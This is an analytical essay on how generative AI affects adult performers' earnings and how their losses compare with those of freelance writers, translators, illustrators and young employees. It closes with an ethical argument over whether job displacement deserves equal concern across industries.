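The figures differ mostly because they count different people. The $1,300 is the average for accounts on one site, including abandoned ones. A performer who earns most of her money on another platform counts as a low earner. SWR Data surveyed working creators and asked about all their adult income. Even in its sample, only 35% depended entirely on adult work, and 51% had income from outside the industry.

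Both figures are means, so neither describes a typical creator. Company accounts give totals, which can only produce a mean. If 60 of a site's 100 accounts earn nothing, 39 earn $500 a year and one earns $110,500, the mean is $1,300 and the median is zero. SWR Data's mean works out at about $4,900 a month, but 69.3% of its respondents earned $5,000 or less, so a creator earning the mean makes more than roughly two-thirds of the sample.

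Creators outside the adult industry show the same gap. TheWrap's *Creators’ Average Annual Income Is Less Than $45,000 Despite Industry Boom* reports that in 2025 creators earned an average of $11,400 per paid advertising campaign, while the median creator earned $3,000.

The size of a claim depends heavily on the baseline. A 30% loss is about $17,600 a year on the higher average and $390 on the lower one. Multiplying SWR Data's average by the number of OnlyFans accounts would imply that the site pays creators about 45 times what it does. Earnings in the survey also rose with experience, from around $16,000 a year for newer creators to $74,000 for those with at least five years in the trade, though part of that difference is survivorship bias. A performer's own yearly statements from each platform are a far better baseline than any of these averages.

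### What the research on AI has measured

Generated sexual content is easy to find and often free. *AI-generated pornography opens new doors—and raises new questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Valerie Lapointe and colleagues of 36 English-language websites that let users generate it. About 80% offered still images, 42% offered video and 44% offered a chatbot or virtual partner. Nearly all (97%) let users pick features such as body type, clothing and setting from a menu. The study shows what performers compete with, but it did not measure customers or sales, so it can't show how much income they lose. The researchers examined only free features, roughly a year before the article appeared in April 2025.

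Audiences seem to prefer images of real people. Easterbrook-Smith cites a 2024 study by Marini and colleagues in which participants reported less arousal at images they believed were AI-generated than at images they believed were real. This is encouraging for performers, but the study did not measure what people buy.

A customer can prefer a performer's video and still choose a generated one because it is free. Suppose a customer values a performer's custom video at $50 and a generated one at $20, and the performer charges $40. If the generated video costs $15, the customer gains more by paying the performer ($10 against $5). If it is free, the customer gains $20 by generating it, and the performer would have to charge less than $30 to keep the sale.

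The preference also depends on what viewers believe, so a seller who hides that an image is AI-generated avoids the penalty. Generated material is also getting harder to recognise. The computer scientist Hany Farid found in 2025 that people identified AI-generated voices correctly only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Marini and colleagues' study is older, so it is a poor guide to how many customers would notice today.

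The available figures on creators' own use of AI are also old. Mashable's *Most adult creators use AI in their work, new data says* (2024) reports an SWR Data survey of more than 400 creators in July and August 2024, in which 62% used AI tools. Most of those users wanted ideas for content, but 28% had generated content, 18% had used AI to chat with fans and 8% had made an interactive version of themselves. If those shares refer to AI users rather than all respondents, about 5% of the whole sample had made one. Opinion was split, with 36% seeing AI as positive and 37% as negative. These answers are about AI as a tool, and a creator who uses it to write captions can still lose subscribers to it.

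A more recent study, Varen's *Deepfakes and Sex Work*, covers harms and benefits across Europe and Central Asia. The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance (ESWA), a network of more than 100 organisations, published it in July 2026. The study draws on interviews and on an anonymous survey, run through an open link that closed in September 2025. ESWA's *Call For Participantants* invited people to interviews only if deepfakes had already harmed them or AI tools had helped them in their work.

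The interviews can't show how common harm or benefit is, because they included only people who had been affected. The survey also closed before the large wave of fake sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, in early 2026.

### What customers may keep paying for

Live contact is probably the hardest service to replace. Customers at a live show can ask for something and watch the performer respond, which attracts them and lets them test whether the performer is real. But Lapointe told Dolan that users of some generator sites could already hold phone calls with invented companions. Live performers will keep their advantage only as long as customers can tell them from AI companions or care about the difference.

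Well-known performers also have an advantage, as film stars do. Fans of de Matteo or Elizabeth pay to see someone they already know from the screen. Less famous creators can build a similar attachment over years of posts and messages. Creators who sell images without a large following are more at risk from AI, because their customers may not care who is in the picture.

AI systems may or may not reduce demand for custom videos. Customers who want a particular scenario can now choose it from a menu, but this doesn't replace having a particular performer make the video for them.

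Easterbrook-Smith is probably too optimistic about paid messages. The article discounts chatbots, arguing that they break the illusion by contradicting themselves and inventing details about the performer's life. That argument relies on reviews from 2023 and 2024, and language models have since become much better at staying consistent. Creators also weaken their own position if fans find out that software writes their replies.

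### Digital doubles, fakes and piracy

Some performers have licensed their own digital replicas to sites where fans pay to chat. Klein (2026) reports in *MIT Technology Review* that Kiki Daire signed with one, Spicey AI, and believed the contract would help her act against unauthorised copies. The site closed a few months later. Performers have published little about what these replicas earn, and gross fees would overstate the gain if fans chat with the replica instead of buying the performer's own messages.

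Scammers can use unauthorised replicas of performers to take money from fans. A fan told the performer Tanya Tate that he had sent $20,000 to a scammer who used a generated version of her. Tate's loss is what he and the other victims would otherwise have paid her, which in his case might be less than $20,000, plus what she loses if the affair damages her reputation. Some of the victims blamed her and posted false statements about her online.

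Another performer, Octavia Red, fears that instead of subscribing to her sites, viewers will watch fake videos of her doing things she refuses to do. Her fear is reasonable, but she had no figures for lost subscriptions. Comparing her cancellations before and after a widely shared fake appeared would provide some figures.

Old studio contracts may let producers use AI to make new scenes without hiring the performer again. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told Klein that some contracts allow the publisher to use the recordings with any technology invented later. When performers signed, that meant moving a film from tape to disc. If courts read the clause to cover AI-generated scenes, performers would in effect have sold that use for a one-time fee that took no account of AI.

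Performers can also lose sales to AI characters that copy somebody else. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) describes a lawsuit by women who say men used their personal photographs to build AI adult influencers. One of the women was working as a personal assistant. If a character like that draws subscribers away from an adult creator, the creator has no likeness claim, just as a soundalike actor has none when a company licenses the star's voice.

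AI has also made ordinary piracy easier. Pirates can copy videos from behind a paywall, change a performer's hair or the background to make the copy harder to recognise, and run fake accounts that collect fans' money. XBIZ's *Porn Piracy* (2026), a trade press report, quotes an anti-piracy specialist whose firm closed 13 linked websites and saw 15 replace them. Several of its sources sell protection against piracy, so they profit from alarm about it. Piracy predates AI by decades, so a claimant should count only losses from the increase in piracy since these tools appeared, and exclude viewers who would never have paid.

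All the sex workers interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*, an investigation into fake sexual images, said they had lost income because they had become afraid to advertise in their usual places. The reporter, Ana Ornelas, is also a policy officer at ESWA, and she interviewed people whom the fakes had already harmed. AI helped cause their losses, but it didn't displace them, because no software did their work. Limiting generated competitors would not help them, but removing fake images faster might.

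Fakes can also substitute for paid work, since someone who makes a fake image of a sex worker gets a version of what she sells without paying her. AlgorithmWatch cites an estimate that apps for making such images have had 483 million downloads and earned more than $122 million, or about 25 cents a download. Most users evidently paid very little, so the apps' revenue is almost useless for estimating how much spending on real performers they replaced.

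### The data that would separate AI from other causes

No strong causal estimate exists of how much income adult performers have lost to AI. Surveys show that incomes fell, laboratory work shows a preference for real people, and case reports show several ways performers can lose money. None of these studies or reports compares performers' earnings with what they would have earned without AI.

The platforms could make that comparison, because they know what each customer bought, when, and usually from where. American states introduced age-verification laws at different times, while AI tools became available in all of them at once. The invented figures below show how this difference in timing helps separate the effects of the laws from those of AI. They give the change over a year in customers' spending on a fixed group of creators, including those who stopped working.

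| Customers' location | Live shows | Subscriptions and messages |
|---|---|---|
| States without an age-verification law | −2% | −10% |
| States with a new law | −12% | −30% |

In states without an age-verification law, subscriptions and messages fell 8 points more than live shows. Such a law can't explain that gap, so it is a first estimate of the loss to AI. The larger falls in the other states mostly reflect the law. The estimate would need checking, because censorship on social media probably also hurts subscriptions more than live shows. A creator who loses customers in one state might also post less for everyone, which would make the laws look less harmful than they are.

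Payment companies could test substitution more directly by checking whether customers who start paying for a generator or a virtual companion then spend less on human creators than similar customers who don't. The comparison should begin several months before each customer signs up, in case people turn to generated content after losing interest in a creator.

The cleanest test would be for a platform that hosts both human and AI-generated content to show clearly labelled generated profiles to a random half of its customers for three months, then compare what the two halves spend on human creators. Platforms routinely run such tests on prices and page layouts, so the main obstacle is that they have little reason to publish the results. Without platform data, a performers' organisation could ask the same creators for their platform statements every year, broken down by service, and ask those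 who lost customers what the customers bought instead.

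## How performers' losses compare with those of other workers

Researchers know more about AI's effect on freelance writers, translators and illustrators than on performers, because freelance platforms record the jobs that clients post. These freelancers are also the closest comparison, since they too are usually paid by the job and lose income when clients stop hiring them. Young employees in occupations exposed to AI have also fallen behind, but economists disagree about the cause.

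### Freelance writers, translators and illustrators

A well-known study, *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), compared jobs on a large freelance platform that AI could do with jobs that needed manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the manual jobs. Posts for image work fell by 17% after image generators came out. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid better, but more freelancers competed for each one.

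In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023. They sorted the posts into 116 groups of skills, used a language model to label each group as replaceable by AI, complementary to it or unaffected, and checked the labels by hand. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 20–50% below its expected trend. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, and writing "About Us" pages for websites by 59%. The losses were largest in jobs lasting one to three weeks.

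The estimated loss depends heavily on the comparison. Posts for replaceable skills fell by only 7% in absolute terms but by 25% relative to unaffected skills, which implies that demand for the unaffected skills grew by about a quarter. If demand for writing and translation would have grown as fast without AI, 25% is the better estimate of the loss, and counting only the drop in posts would miss most of it.

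Freelancers' earnings fell much less than the number of job posts. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, and summarise the results in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. Copyeditors, proofreaders and others in exposed occupations won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less in the six to eight months after the tools came out. The losses were still growing when the data ended. Earnings may have fallen less than posts partly because many posts never lead to a contract and freelancers can take other kinds of work. Similarly, a 20% fall in casting notices would not prove that actors' income had fallen 20%.

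These results come from before AI agents could complete whole projects with little supervision. The comparison groups are also out of date. Hui and colleagues treated video editing as almost unaffected by AI, which was reasonable in 2022, but using it as a comparison today would hide losses.

More recent figures suggest that demand has kept falling. According to 虎嗅, the data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025 and found that posts fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was reducing business on contracts of $500 or less. Vollna's count has no comparison group, and posts fell in 11 of its 12 categories, so some clients may simply have left the platform. The steeper fall in entry-level work is better evidence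 that AI is reducing demand, although clients may also have started asking for more experience.

### Lower prices and a smaller reward for skill

AI can also change which freelancers get hired. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used each freelancer's profile, work history and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win, then measured how much each factor contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, signs of skill such as education, experience and client ratings became 7.8% less important in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed work. Price became 1.1% more important, and clients shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

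The changes are small, but they grew over time. The study leaves out people who had closed their accounts by March 2026. If many of them were skilled freelancers who refused to cut their rates, the true change is larger.

Hui and colleagues likewise found that freelancers with the best records lost the most. In screen acting, by contrast, the most famous micro-drama actors have kept their value. Readers rarely know who edited a text, so a copyeditor is closer to the narrator of a training video than to a star.

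Some freelancers say the threat of replacement has already lowered their prices. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025. Israt Jahan said that clients who offered her less told her they could also do the work with AI. Sajjad Hossain said freelancers he knew used to refuse to design a logo for less than $5, but now some charged $1 to $3. He blamed this first on inexperienced designers who undercut the others, and then on AI. Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews show how prices can fall but not how often they do.

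Some freelancers have gained. In the data from Teutloff and colleagues, demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24% and demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork released in November 2026, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed budgets were about 52% higher than for similar projects, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. The larger budgets seem mostly to reflect larger jobs, since freelancers hired by the hour also worked about 41% more hours on AI-related projects.

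### Young employees in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs, and experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI kept pace with other workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Base pay hardly changed, and most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from workers leaving.

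Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the fall in job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI to interest rates. Advertisements in those occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which the economists consider sensitive to borrowing costs. Exposed occupations also lost more advertisements in early 2020, too early for generative AI to be the cause. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but readers can check the dates independently.

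They also argue that ageing exaggerates the damage to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age and stops hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26, no new 22-year-olds join, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size. This explains why a hiring freeze shows up first among the youngest workers, but not the disputed point of why hiring slowed more in exposed jobs.

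In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, used earlier research to show that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. They conceded that other causes probably explain at least some of the fall among young workers before 2024, because the fall became significant only that year once they allowed for each firm's overall growth or decline. Their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

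*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public data to compare young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others. It finds that young workers' relative employment had fallen about 16% by the end of 2025, similar to the falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time their employment seems to have held up. A second data source showed a fall of 12%, or 2% under a different calculation. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the decline to AI or rule out interest rates as a cause.

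Newer evidence ties the fall in hiring more closely to AI agents. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, identified American companies whose share prices tended to move with the amount of work people gave to agents. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, an agent that writes software, companies whose exposure to agents was one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over six months. Only the fall in non-senior jobs was statistically significant. Use of AI in general had no such relationship with hiring. Because share prices reflect investors' expectations, the measure could pick up other differences between companies. However, interest rates alone would not easily produce a pattern specific to agents.

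AI has probably reduced the hiring of young employees since about 2024, though nobody has established by how much. The cause of the 2026 losses among micro-drama actors is clearer, because some companies kept their scripts and replaced the cast with AI. But the payroll study measures employment more reliably than any source on those actors.

### How well AI agents do paid freelance projects

Other trades may soon face the kind of competition that performers already face. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of whether an AI agent can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. The test includes 240 projects in 23 fields, which together represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 a project. An agent's score is the share of projects in which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's.

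The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, which corresponds to about six successes in 240 projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8% (about 38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% (about 99 projects), about twice the score of its nearest competitors.

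The rise in the success rate changes which option is cheaper. The July test allowed the leading model up to $150 of computing per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, a client who paid that much for every attempt and threw away the failures would have spent about $950 per success, more than the average professional's fee. At 41.3%, the cost would be about $360. The client would also have to spend time checking the work, and many clients would pay extra for someone who can answer questions and make changes.

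Larger jobs may soon be at risk too. Losses on freelance platforms began with short, cheap contracts, but agents on the index did no worse on projects that take people longer. One project was a 60-second animated advertisement to accompany a voice-over the client had already recorded. Animators who do such work now compete with software that can deliver the finished product, as narrators have for several years.

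The index measures what AI agents can do, not job losses, and clients may not know about the tools or trust them. Its projects cover video, animation and audio but not acting.

### Comparing the trades on six features

A loss of the same size can do more damage in one trade than in another. The table compares seven trades on how fast the loss came, how much of the paid work AI can replace, whether the system copies the worker's voice or likeness, and what protection and alternatives the worker has.

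| Trade | Speed of loss | Paid work AI can replace | Copies the worker's own person | Unemployment insurance (US) | Bargaining power | Next-best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen actors | Months in Chinese micro-dramas; little measured in Hollywood | Whole roles in micro-dramas; mostly extras elsewhere | Sometimes | Often, after enough payroll work | Strong union in Hollywood; none for micro-drama actors | Theme parks, deliveries, production |
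| Voice performers | A few years | Most simple narration; less character work | Sometimes | Rarely for freelance sessions | Union for some work; little on casting sites | Other acting, if they can get it |
| Adult performers | Not measured | Images and clips; fewer live shows | Sometimes | Rarely | Weak against platforms and banks | Varies; about half already earn money elsewhere |
| Translators | 23% fewer posts within ten months | Most routine documents | No | Rarely if freelance | Weak | Correcting machine translations |
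| Illustrators | 17% fewer posts for image work in early data | Most simple images | No, though it can imitate a style | Rarely if freelance | Weak | Other design or writing, also exposed |
| Junior programmers | 19% gap in three and a half years, for all young workers in exposed jobs | Much routine coding | No | Not for those never hired | Weak when hiring is slow | Specialised work, which often needs experience |
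| Factory workers | Decades | Repetitive tasks | No | Usually | Unions in some plants | Often service work at lower pay |

The percentages are measurements, while the other entries are judgements. The row for factory workers describes industrial robots rather than generative AI. The speeds are hard to compare because a fall in job posts, a gap in employment and a fall in pay are different outcomes.

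Brookings describes freelancers' early losses as similar in size to economists' estimates of the losses from industrial robots. Robots spread through factories over decades, while the freelancers' losses came within eight months. Factory workers had more time to retrain or retire, although a plant closure could still put hundreds out of work on the same day.

Performers differ most clearly from other workers in that their own face or voice can be copied. A translation system may have learned from a translator's work, but its customers don't think they are reading that translator. Illustrators are closer to performers, since software can imitate a recognisable style. But an actor who loses a part to an invented AI character loses work in much the same way as a translator replaced by software.

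Access to unemployment insurance depends more on how people are employed than on their trade. Actors on American payrolls may qualify between jobs if they have enough recent work. Freelance translators and adult creators generally can't claim when customers leave. Junior programmers who never found a first job generally can't claim either, since they have no lost wages to insure. Many of the young people in the payroll study are in this position, because their losses came mainly from jobs that employers never filled.

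Performers' bargaining power varies widely. Hollywood actors have a strong union and more of it than nearly anyone else in the table. Many other performers, including voice actors who find work through casting sites and adult creators who depend on a platform, mostly negotiate alone, as translators and illustrators do. Brookings notes that freelancers have faced legal obstacles when they tried to form unions.

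How long a loss lasts depends on the next-best job available. Hossain, the Bangladeshi designer, moved to academic writing when logo prices fell, but AI can write too. An actor who turns to voice work has the same problem. Programmers can move into building AI systems, where demand has grown, though nearly half of the AI-related IT projects that 虎嗅 describes called for expert experience. Nobody has followed any of these groups long enough to compare their earnings in their new jobs, which would be a better measure of lasting damage than the number of jobs lost.

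### Workers whom job-loss research leaves out

In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet* argued that studies of AI and work miss some of the most common uses of the technology. Its main example was an Anthropic paper that matched the tasks in each occupation with what people use Claude for, but left out AI-generated pornography and "slop", the cheaply made AI material that fills social media and search results. According to 404 Media, this material costs adult performers, artists, journalists and small businesses money, and researchers may be too embarrassed to study it.

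The criticism of the data is right. People who generate sexual images mostly use specialist sites, so records from one general chatbot are weak evidence of how much competition adult performers face. The claim that squeamishness explains the gap is harder to test, and it isn't needed, since the same data also miss specialist voice services. The article shows a gap in the research but doesn't estimate how much income has been lost.

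Slop can reduce a creator's income in a way that task-based studies aren't designed to detect. If generated posts push a performer's page down the search results, fewer customers find it, even if no customer buys generated content instead. These lost sales are harm from AI but not displacement, like the income sex workers lose when fakes make them afraid to advertise.

The payroll data have a different gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only full-time employees, and few of the companies in their sample have fewer than ten workers, so the data leave out self-employed narrators, adult creators and actors hired for a day. The group outside payroll data may also be growing. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and reports that 38% now freelance, up from 28% a year earlier. Upwork profits from freelancing, and its survey doesn't cover performers. But if young people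 are moving from employment to freelance work, some of them would appear in payroll data as lost jobs, and their later income wouldn't appear.

The freelance studies partly answer 404 Media. Hui and colleagues chose Upwork because ordinary employment adjusts slowly and official statistics may miss the early effects of AI. Their method could also work for some performers, since platforms such as Upwork list voice-over jobs. It can't cover adult creators, whose customers buy directly from them on other sites. Makridis's study of artists used a household survey that included freelancers, but it scored actors as almost unexposed to AI.

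Surveys can reach people whom payroll data miss, if they ask the right people the right questions. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon reports a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI. Comparing that 3% with the 21% of NAVA's respondents who had lost voice work to AI would suggest that voice actors are seven times as likely to have lost work to AI.

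But Dixon asked about losing a job, while NAVA also counts people who lost a single booking. Both surveys rely on volunteers, though YouGov chose its sample to resemble the whole employed population.

Dixon's poll left out people without work, but this can explain little of the difference. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time, so even if a quarter of the unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, the overall share would rise only from 3% to about 3.9%. A better comparison would come from asking random samples of performers and of other freelancers the same questions, such as how much income from regular clients they had lost since 2023 and what those clients used instead.

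## Should displacement count equally in every industry?

Actors, translators and junior programmers can all lose income to AI, but they don't get equal sympathy. Some people who sign petitions for actors have never worried about translators. Others worry about film actors but wouldn't mind if generated videos replaced adult performers. According to the consistency argument, job losses to technology deserve the same concern in every industry.

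1. Losing a livelihood to technology is bad for the worker.
2. How bad it is for the worker doesn't depend on what the worker made or sold.
3. So workers who suffer equal losses deserve equal concern, whatever their industry.

Losses here are equal when they do equal harm, even if the percentages differ. The harm depends on how much income the worker loses, for how long, and what other work is available. The comparison of seven trades showed that trades differ on these points. The argument therefore implies that an actor and a car-seat maker with equal losses have the same claim, but not that every displaced worker does.

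The third step also relies on an unstated assumption that concern for displaced workers should depend only on the harm to them. Many objections are about this assumption. A person can agree that an actor and a factory worker suffer equally and still want the public to do more for actors, because audiences would also lose something if actors were displaced.

### Protect everyone or protect no one

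The argument that equal losses deserve equal treatment doesn't settle whether to help all displaced workers or none of them. Welty, who blogs about AI and work, thinks writers get special sympathy because they write the articles, while elevator and switchboard operators lost their jobs with little public protest. *Why your job matters more than mine* concludes that everyone deserves protection. Another reader could accept the same history and conclude that nobody owes the writers anything, since nobody owed the elevator operators anything.

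People who agree that displacement should count equally in every industry can still disagree about whether to help actors. Someone who is sure that actors deserve help will conclude that elevator operators did too, while someone who is sure that elevator operators had no claim will conclude that actors have none. Each needs a separate reason for the starting judgement.

In *"Technological Unemployment" and the Writers' Strike*, the philosopher Arnet (2023) makes a case for generous support. Arnet treats losing a job to new technology as bad luck, because nobody can expect workers to predict every major technological change. On that view, society should respond as it does to a disaster, with unemployment insurance and help finding new work. This reasoning applies to any industry, since people who send flood relief don't ask what each victim did for a living.

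An argument on the other side is that workers are also customers. An actor has benefited all her life from cheap clothes, phone calls and food that machines made possible, and other people bore the losses from those changes. The reply is that the benefits reach everyone in small amounts, while the losses fall on a few people all at once. Treating every industry consistently would still leave open whether any losses justify public action.

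Past neglect is a weak reason for doing nothing now. Few people helped switchboard operators, but that doesn't show that neglecting them was right, and refusing to help actors would do nothing for the operators. Similarly, a union officer who never spoke up for translators may be hypocritical but still right about actors.

### Film actors and adult performers, artists and factory workers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a film actor and an adult creator each earn $40,000 a year, and that generated video reduces each one's income by $15,000 a year for two years. They pay the same rent and have the same chance of finding other work. Anyone who wants to help only the actor has to name a difference between the two that justifies excluding the creator.

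Koltai, interviewed by AlgorithmWatch for its investigation of fake sexual images, said people seem "less sympathetic towards sex workers", who usually aren't seen as victims. Koltai was talking about fakes rather than lost work, but the same attitude would probably affect how people respond when adult performers say AI has displaced them.

The evidence that AI took work from Chinese micro-drama actors is much stronger than the evidence that it has reduced adult creators' incomes, so a legislator could reasonably act for the actors first. But the weaker evidence is a reason to collect more data on adult creators, and it doesn't make their losses matter less once they have shown them.

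The same question applies to people who defend artists but accepted the loss of factory, switchboard and translation jobs. Welty's examples illustrate this, though some are poor comparisons. Factory jobs disappeared for several reasons, including foreign competition, so a fair comparison would count only the jobs that went to machines. Welty also says that AI had cost no writers their jobs. But clients on freelance platforms were posting far fewer writing jobs by then, whatever the number of formal layoffs, so writers were defending their income as well as their prestige.

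Translators are a better comparison because their losses are recent and come from the same technology. When a distributor switches a series to AI dubbing, the translator who adapted its dialogue and the actors who voiced it can lose work at the same time. Someone who supports the actors but not the translator can't justify the difference by the timing of the losses, the employer or the technology.

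Ordinary purchases are a problem for the opposite view. Many performers use tax software instead of paying an accountant, and few people would say this wrongs the accountant. If that is acceptable, consistency suggests that a small producer who buys a synthetic voice hasn't necessarily wronged a narrator. But a person can think neither purchase was wrong and still think both the accountant and the narrator should get help.

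### Reasons for treating some trades differently

Perhaps the most common reason for favouring artists is that culture has a value beyond pay. Daniel Mügge, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, makes this case in *AI Is Threatening More Than Just Creative Jobs* (Social Europe, 2024). He argues that automating writing is different from using a machine to sort rubbish, because people create to communicate and to understand themselves. He also argues that routine commissions, such as jingles and website illustrations, support people who later become famous or who teach music to children.

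Mügge describes a loss to everyone, which can happen without displacement. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Future of Artistic Labor* describes a hypothetical case in which actors still have jobs but perform AI-written plays that are never more than average. Audiences would lose something even though the actors kept their pay. Displacement can also happen without any loss to culture, as when a narrator of training videos loses a livelihood.

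The value of culture is therefore a reason to fund good work, and the money might go to artists who have never lost a job to AI. Mügge's point about routine commissions brings the two concerns closer together by giving the public a reason to care about ordinary paid work. But the point also applies outside the arts, since a factory that stops taking apprentices loses its future experts too.

A second proposed difference is that AI can copy a performer's own face or voice. The Daily Beast's *How Porn Stars Are Fighting Back Against AI* describes an adult performer's likeness as her income stream, so an unauthorised copy can be both an insult and a financial loss. The performer Blake Blossom told the site that a company had made sex dolls of her without her consent or any payment, which is wrong whether or not she lost any bookings.

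Displacement can also happen with consent. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) reports that the OnlyFans performer sells an AI version of herself that offers personalised chats, photos, videos and live calls. Nobody has misused her likeness, but if the twin can serve many customers at once, other creators may lose customers. 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers* reports that the site Lustery has promised not to replace its performers with AI without their consent. That promise doesn't protect them from a competitor's invented characters.

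Copying a person without consent is a wrong in its own right, and it should count equally across industries too. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, doubts that many people would think a pornographic fake of an OnlyFans model less wrong than one of Italy's prime minister. If a company used a worker's recordings to build the product that replaced her, she has a stronger claim to a share of what it earns, as does a translator whose translations trained the software that replaced him.

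Some people defend performers on the ground that performing is a vocation. This is relevant to displacement, because losing work that gives life meaning is worse than losing the same income from a job one disliked. Screen actors may also find it harder than painters to continue without pay, because they need a production and painters can work alone. However, a sense of vocation varies more between people than between trades. Welty quotes the scholar Gavin Mueller, who describes the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, as people who took pride in their work. Some programmers and translators feel the same, and some actors mainly want to pay the bills. If the loss of a vocation counts, it should count for anyone who can show it.

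Losses from displacement also depend on how easily workers can find other jobs, and the differences can be large. Suppose two workers each lose a job that pays $40,000. One finds another at $38,000 after a month and loses about $7,200 over two years. The other takes six months to find one at $25,000 and loses $42,500 over the same period, almost six times as much. Under the consistency argument, the two need not receive the same help, because their losses aren't equal.

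This reason doesn't always favour the workers who get the most sympathy. An experienced actor may have skills that theme parks or teaching companies want, while future employers may hold an adult performer's videos against her. But many adult creators already have other income. It is better to look at what displaced people went on to earn than to assume that one trade is more adaptable than another.

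The last proposed difference is that adult work is harmful, so its replacement is welcome. The harm might be to performers, viewers or society. If it is to performers, stunt work is a useful comparison, because it is dangerous and computer-generated stunts hurt nobody. A dangerous job may be worth replacing, but the person who did it still has to earn a living, and few people would conclude that a stunt performer who loses work to software deserves less help than an actor in the same film.

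If pornography harms viewers or society, generated pornography could do the same, so replacing performers wouldn't remove the harm. But the objection does show a limit of the consistency argument, whose second step is plausible only for work that doesn't wrong other people. Few people think a telephone scammer who loses income to automated scams deserves public help, because he was never entitled to that income. To exclude adult performers on this ground, someone would have to argue that selling sexual content to consenting adults wrongs somebody, as a scam does. If that argument succeeded, it would be a reason to restrict the whole trade, including the AI companies that would replace the performers.

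### Is generated pornography better because nobody is exploited?

Some pornography performers work under pressure or in bad conditions. A generated video has no performer who could suffer on set, so each one that replaces a filmed video should reduce the total harm. Arnet (2024), in *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert's Dilemma*, notes that AI could relieve worries about working conditions in the industry but could also reduce jobs and wages. How good or bad AI pornography looks then depends on whether the harms that matter most come from making the images or from the images themselves.

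The argument is sound where making the material is itself abuse, because abuse is a crime and nobody loses legitimate work when it stops. It has several weaknesses when applied to ordinary adult work.

The argument for giving less weight to job losses in an exploitative industry assumes that AI will replace the exploited performers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 performers work in exploitative conditions and that AI removes 30 of the 100 jobs, at the same rate in both groups. Six exploited performers lose their work, and so do 24 others who had chosen it on acceptable terms. The remaining 14 exploited performers now compete for fewer jobs, which makes it harder for them to refuse bad conditions.

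AI may not affect all adult work equally. If it mostly replaced standardised studio scenes, as Easterbrook-Smith expects, it might remove more of the work in which a producer controls the set. Heather Berg, a feminist studies professor, told Salon in *Sex workers are fighting to own their likenesses in an AI world* (2026) that sites such as OnlyFans have made adult workers less dependent on managers, directors and producers, but more dependent on platforms that exploit them in other ways. If AI instead drew customers away from independent creators, it would reduce the part of the trade where performers have more control over their work.

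Generated material isn't always free of exploitation either, because it may depend on people whose likeness or recordings a company used without asking.

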